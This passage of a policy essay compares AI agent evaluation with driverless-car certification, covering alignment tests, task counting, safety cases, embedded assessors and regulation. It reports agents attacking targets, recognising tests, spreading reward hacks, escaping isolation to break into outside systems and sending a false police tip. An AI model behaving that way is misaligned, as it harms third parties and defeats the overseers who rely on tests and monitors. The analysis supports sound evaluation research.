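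| Model | Runs with an attempt | What complicates the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Often ran out of room for text before finishing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Stated in 24% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated |
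| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Mostly declined because an attack was harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Mostly stopped because of practical obstacles |

Recognizing a test can bias these results in either direction. An agent that believes its targets are simulated may attack when it otherwise wouldn't, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer Anthropic models are better aligned or better at spotting the test. The zero for GPT-5.5 is also less reassuring than it looks, because a model that stops when an attack is difficult might go ahead when it is easy. InterFuser likewise passed its traffic-light tests for a bad reason.

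More tests of the same kind don't help. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it believes the task is real. The tests will show a failure rate of 0.5%, and running a million of them will only make that wrong estimate more precise.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026), none of the models tested could reliably tell the test transcripts from real deployment data. But later that year, AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay of the incident because the model recognised the simulation too often. Testers therefore have to check realism again for each new model. AISI also recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent believed it was in a simulation. This seems right, and it means failures in a test deserve more weight than passes.

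Results from one catalogue don't carry over neatly to another either. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs but attempted an attack in only 1% of AISI's. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view in its title about Gray Swan's results, and that view may still hold as a general tendency. Foretellix is much less confident that its methods can help with strategic deception than with ordinary faults, because a model could choose its behaviour to defeat the test plan (*When is misalignment just a bug?*, 2026).

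### A competent and careful human assistant

For some tasks, evaluators could compare the agent with people directly. They could give the same 500 emails to the agent and to 20 experienced assistants, then have managers judge the results without knowing who produced them. But they couldn't easily build an equivalent of the UN's model drivers, which work because an emergency on the road lasts a few seconds and involves a few measurable quantities. No similar model predicts how a careful assistant would answer an angry supplier, so evaluators would need real assistants for each new set of tasks.

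The human standard may also be too low. Suppose a fraudster takes over a supplier's email account and sends an invoice with the right order number and new bank details. A careful human assistant might pay it, so the loss would count as unpreventable under the logic of the UN models. But an agent could compare the details with every earlier invoice in seconds. Fooling the agent also matters more, because if 10,000 companies use the same one, a fraudster who finds a wording that works can try it on all of them.

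In other cases, comparing the agent with a competent human is easy but adds little. No competent assistant told to post results only to Slack would break through a security barrier to publish them elsewhere. Evaluators can call that a failure without the comparison, but they have to think of testing for it.

Comparing AI agents with human assistants statistically would require knowing how often human assistants make serious mistakes. Police record many car crashes, but nobody keeps comparable public records of assistants who pay false invoices or forward confidential files, and employers have little reason to publish their own.

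### Counting tasks instead of miles

Instead of miles, evaluators could count the agent's tasks, actions, hours or pounds spent, and the choice would change how safe the agent appears. "Order a chair" and "reorganise our suppliers" are each one task, but the second might involve thousands of actions. If evaluators counted actions, an agent that took 50 needless steps for every purchase would appear safer.

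The choice of what to include matters even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds.

| Incidents | Runs or transcripts | Rate |
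|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 4 | 481 million, including many tasks with no connection to hacking | 1 in 120 million |
| Anthropic: 3 | 141,000 cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI: 10 | 122 runs of one challenge with internet access | 1 in 12 |

The last row isn't directly comparable because the AISI incidents are separate from those in the other rows and all come from a single challenge. The first two rows describe nearly the same incidents, yet their rates differ by a factor of about 2,500. A company that wanted to look safe could choose the larger denominator. The fair denominator is the set of tasks in which the failure could have happened, which is hard to define before anyone has seen the failure.

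Many reports of AI agents misbehaving don't include the number of tasks the agents completed. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehavior and rates 121 of them as severe. Without a count of completed tasks, these reports can't be used to calculate a rate, just as Cruise's crash count couldn't be without its mileage.

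Suppose evaluators agree on which tasks to test. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that an agent has fewer than one serious failure per million tasks takes about three million representative tasks with no serious failures. One company running 200 tasks a day would need about 41 years, but 10,000 companies each running that many would need a day and a half. Agents can therefore build up a record much faster than cars can, though only after release, when any failures affect real people.

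Evaluators must also detect the failures. A person who spent ten minutes checking each task would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, to check three million tasks. An AI monitor could check them faster but would miss some failures. UK AISI used one to look for cheating in its tests and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. If a monitor catches half of all serious failures, evaluators need six million tasks with no detected failure to support the same claim.

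The rule also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when agents see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% then cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In the extreme case, where one failure always spreads to the whole network, three million tasks split among such networks, one per agent, would count as only about 11,700 independent trials. The evaluators could then claim only that fewer than one network in 3,900 fails.

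The tasks also have to represent what the agent will face next, and some of the people who write to it will be trying to make it fail. Other drivers rarely try to make a robotaxi crash, but a fraudster can send the office agent a hundred versions of a false invoice, see which one it pays, and send that version to every other company with the same agent. A month without failures beforehand would give little warning of this.

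## Whether safety cases and outside assessment work for AI agents

Tests and task counts leave much of the office agent's risk unmeasured. A company that wants to release such an agent therefore has to argue that it is safe enough, and someone outside the company should check that argument. Vehicle regulators use safety cases, audits and reporting duties for this. AI companies have begun to copy all three, mostly by choice.

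### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems write a safety case before major decisions such as a release. They cite driverless cars among the industries that already use safety cases. The case they sketch limits the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people to less than one in 10 million a year. Statistics could never confirm that a system meets this limit, because by the 3/*n* rule it would have to run for 30 million years without such an event, and companies replace their models within months.

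The sketch therefore argues that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts identify the dangerous capabilities, and tests show that the system lacks them, with enough margin to cover a year of improvements in how people prompt it and connect it to other software. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't claim it would be enough.

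Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument and add three others.

| Argument | What it would mean for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Inability | It can't break into other systems, even if it tries |
| Control | The spending cap and the blocked sites would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | It could do harm but won't |
| Deference | A more capable AI adviser, itself shown to be credible, judges it safe |

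A carmaker can't argue that its product is incapable of serious harm, because any car can kill someone. AI developers have relied on this inability argument, but it gets weaker with each new model. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in the UK institute's test, so it plainly has some of the capabilities needed to cause such harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, anticipates this. Anthropic expects the argument about misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) to rest on capability limits at first. Later it would also need monitoring, restricted access and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive or sabotage. By then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, and the policy warns that they could have manipulated the evidence. Vehicle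 inspectors have to guard against false evidence from a carmaker, but not against tampering by the vehicle itself.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings new complexity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that safety cases about AI alignment borrow their name and rationale from other industries but differ significantly from established practice there.

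### A published case beside the shuttle's

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a practice case about Anthropic's own models. It had one internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also covers sabotage. The table compares the sabotage argument with the invented case for a driverless shuttle.

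| | Driverless shuttle | Sabotage by Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No unreasonable risk to people who step out from between parked vehicles | Very low risk that misaligned actions contribute to a catastrophe |
| Evidence | Stopping proof, brake tests, 3,000 tests with dummies, 100,000 filmed passes | Experience with earlier models, training incentives, alignment tests before release |
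| A key assumption | The road is dry and the street stays the same | The models behave in use as they did in tests |
| Estimated risk | In about one pass in 50,000, someone steps out too close for the shuttle to stop | "Very low" |
| Outside reviewer | An authority that can refuse approval | METR, which can't |

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of sabotage by one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It considered several sub-claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence also rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is fair evidence only to the extent that somebody would have noticed one.

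Another part of the February report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this. In a survey of how people used the model, the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field, but it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

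A vehicle authority that received a case like this could withhold approval until the maker supplied better evidence, whereas METR could only publish its criticism and expect Anthropic to revise the report.

Anthropic disclosed in its next report, in August, that an assumption had failed. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had overlooked a gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests for eleven months. It then revised its earlier rating for chemical and biological risks. A safety performance indicator that checked daily whether the classifiers were working might have caught the gap within a day.

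Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large that increase is. The shuttle company, by contrast, could measure how much more often people stepped out too close to a shuttle than expected.

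The trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

### Assessors inside the companies

During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Similarly, a check before sale would have come too late for the Uber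 car that killed a woman in Tempe, because the car was still experimental.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of these arrangements with vehicle approval.

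| Assessor | Access | Limits on what it can publish | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval authority | The safety case, including confidential analysis on the maker's premises, and its own tests | Trade secrets | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six staff over four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo needs confirmation of what employees tell it | No |
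| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | No |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there is no veto, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a power to redact. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

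The condition on employees' statements matters because staff often know about problems that the documents omit. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

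OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors employee-like access in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics objected that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only some of them may talk to employees. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

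Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI has said can delay a release. That committee is the closest thing in these arrangements to an approval authority, but it is part of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

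The other two agreements differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

### What redaction did to one report

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI research would need much stronger safeguards. One way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, which automation could plausibly cause. Anthropic's plans for that point include having at least one disinterested outsider review its Risk Reports. Anthropic itself judges whether it has reached the threshold.

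In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A 1.5% margin is enough for a car to pass a test, but Anthropic also chose how to measure, and only an outsider with access could show how small the margin was.

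METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) openly states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe much of what was missing. A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, and in a letter on 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full report or the missing information because doing so could speed up other developers. White accepted in the letter that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

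Vehicle approval also involves secrecy, but the inspector who reads a carmaker's confidential analysis works for an authority that can refuse approval and answers to a government. For Anthropic's report, the public has to rely on a nonprofit that cannot refuse approval and does not answer to a government.

### How independent the assessors are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses the social ties and that it shares an office building with some AI companies' employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks can't dismiss their supervisors.

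METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shows why that matters. Each company approved which non-public facts appeared in the report and could have withdrawn without any announcement. Assessors who need a company's goodwill to get access again have a reason to be lenient, even if they never act on it.

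AI assessors compare well with car-testing laboratories on financial independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce isn't taking payment either. Carmakers usually pay the laboratories that test their cars for type approval, and they can choose which country's authority to apply to. However, they can't sell a car in Europe without type approval.

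### Noticing harm and reporting it

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which police systems marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

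Waymo's monitoring recorded its first known school-bus violation about a month after the software release that caused it, and cameras on Austin's school buses had been filming violations all along. The police in Philadelphia had no comparable way to detect false tips from an agent. A crash leaves damage and usually a witness, but a false tip looks like any other tip, and the person who receives it may never learn that a machine wrote it. METR cites weeks of public use without a major incident, but this is only modest evidence if agents' mistakes can go unnoticed for two months.

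American operators of driverless cars have to report serious crashes to NHTSA within days. AI developers have narrower duties. California's SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the false tip would not have qualified. Such deadlines also start when the company finds out about an incident, so they can't shorten the time it takes to notice one.

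Voluntary databases fill only part of the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that has an entry for Anthropic's August report. The entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), has a summary written by AI. A list that counts a company's disclosure as an event can't be used to calculate a failure rate, and it may make the most open company look the most dangerous.

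Anthropic responded to its own findings by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was like narrowing a vehicle's operational design domain, which Waymo had refused to do in Austin.

### Recalling a model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer at once, as Waymo did with its cars, and can also switch it off. In its research work, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That is fast enough to interrupt a long intrusion, but an office agent could send dozens of emails in that time.

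Fixing an AI agent is less certain than fixing an autonomous car. Waymo could reverse the order of two rules, but a developer who wants to stop an agent from sending false tips to the police has to retrain the model or add a filter, and then find out whether the model still sends false complaints to a bank. Until the developer knows, withdrawing the agent from that kind of task protects more people than a repair of unknown scope.

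Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can download and run a copy. The EU's AI Act defines a recall as getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The developer can do none of these to a copy on someone else's computer. It can still publish a corrected version and warn users, websites can remove the file, and cloud companies can stop running the model. Car owners ignore recall notices too, but users of a published model can also copy it thousands of times and remove its safeguards, which car owners rarely do with a faulty car.

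OpenAI's policy paper asks governments to require everyone who develops, hosts, deploys or uses AI models to secure the systems they control. Some division of responsibility like this seems unavoidable when weights are public, because the developer no longer controls the copies. A safety case for releasing weights also has to cover modified versions and can't rely on the developer withdrawing the model later, so it should meet a higher standard before release.

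One advantage of public weights is that outsiders can assess a model without involving its developer. METR evaluated two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025, so DeepSeek had no right to redact the results.

### What the law requires

The AI Act has no category for agents, so the rules that apply to an agent depend on the model inside it and on what people use it for. Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and it can demand that a maker restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act doesn't require any authority to approve a model before release, so in this respect it is closer to American car law than to European type approval.

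Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that calls for a report on each model explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, which is close to a safety case. In most cases, the code also calls for evaluation by independent outsiders.

The company with the office agent has lighter duties. It generally has to design the agent so that suppliers know they are dealing with an AI. If staff started using the agent to rank job applicants, it would fall into the Act's high-risk class, which requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release. An agent can therefore change legal category because someone typed a new request, which doesn't happen to a car. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027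 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

Standards for AI agents are at an early stage. In February 2026, the American standards institute NIST began an initiative on voluntary standards for agents, covering security, identity and how agents work with other software. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluators. Anthropic and other companies promised to let assessors in under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary.

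### Whether to copy vehicle certification

People who want to copy the vehicle model can point out that it already deals with learned software, incomplete specifications and makers who know more than their inspectors. The two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, want something like it. In its policy, Anthropic favours having third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are adequate. OpenAI wants stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment.

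Sceptics reply that vehicle certification depends on conditions that AI agents lack. Driving is a bounded task, and everyone agrees that a collision is bad. The physics of braking doesn't change between software versions. Police have recorded crashes for decades, which gives regulators a human crash rate to compare with. Even with those advantages, the UN rules took about ten years.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a related objection to talk of auditing AI companies. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra would rather the evidence were made public first, so that researchers can work out what the standards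 should be.

This objection seems right about pass marks. An authority that certified a general-purpose agent today as free of unreasonable risk couldn't support that claim, and users might trust the certificate. The objection is weaker for agents with narrow permissions, because their makers could support much of the safety case with simple software checks. It is also weaker against the legal powers around vehicle certification. NHTSA could demand records, investigate defects and require recalls long before anyone had a test for automated driving. It used those powers on Cruise and Waymo while the United States still had no federal standard for how a driverless car should drive.
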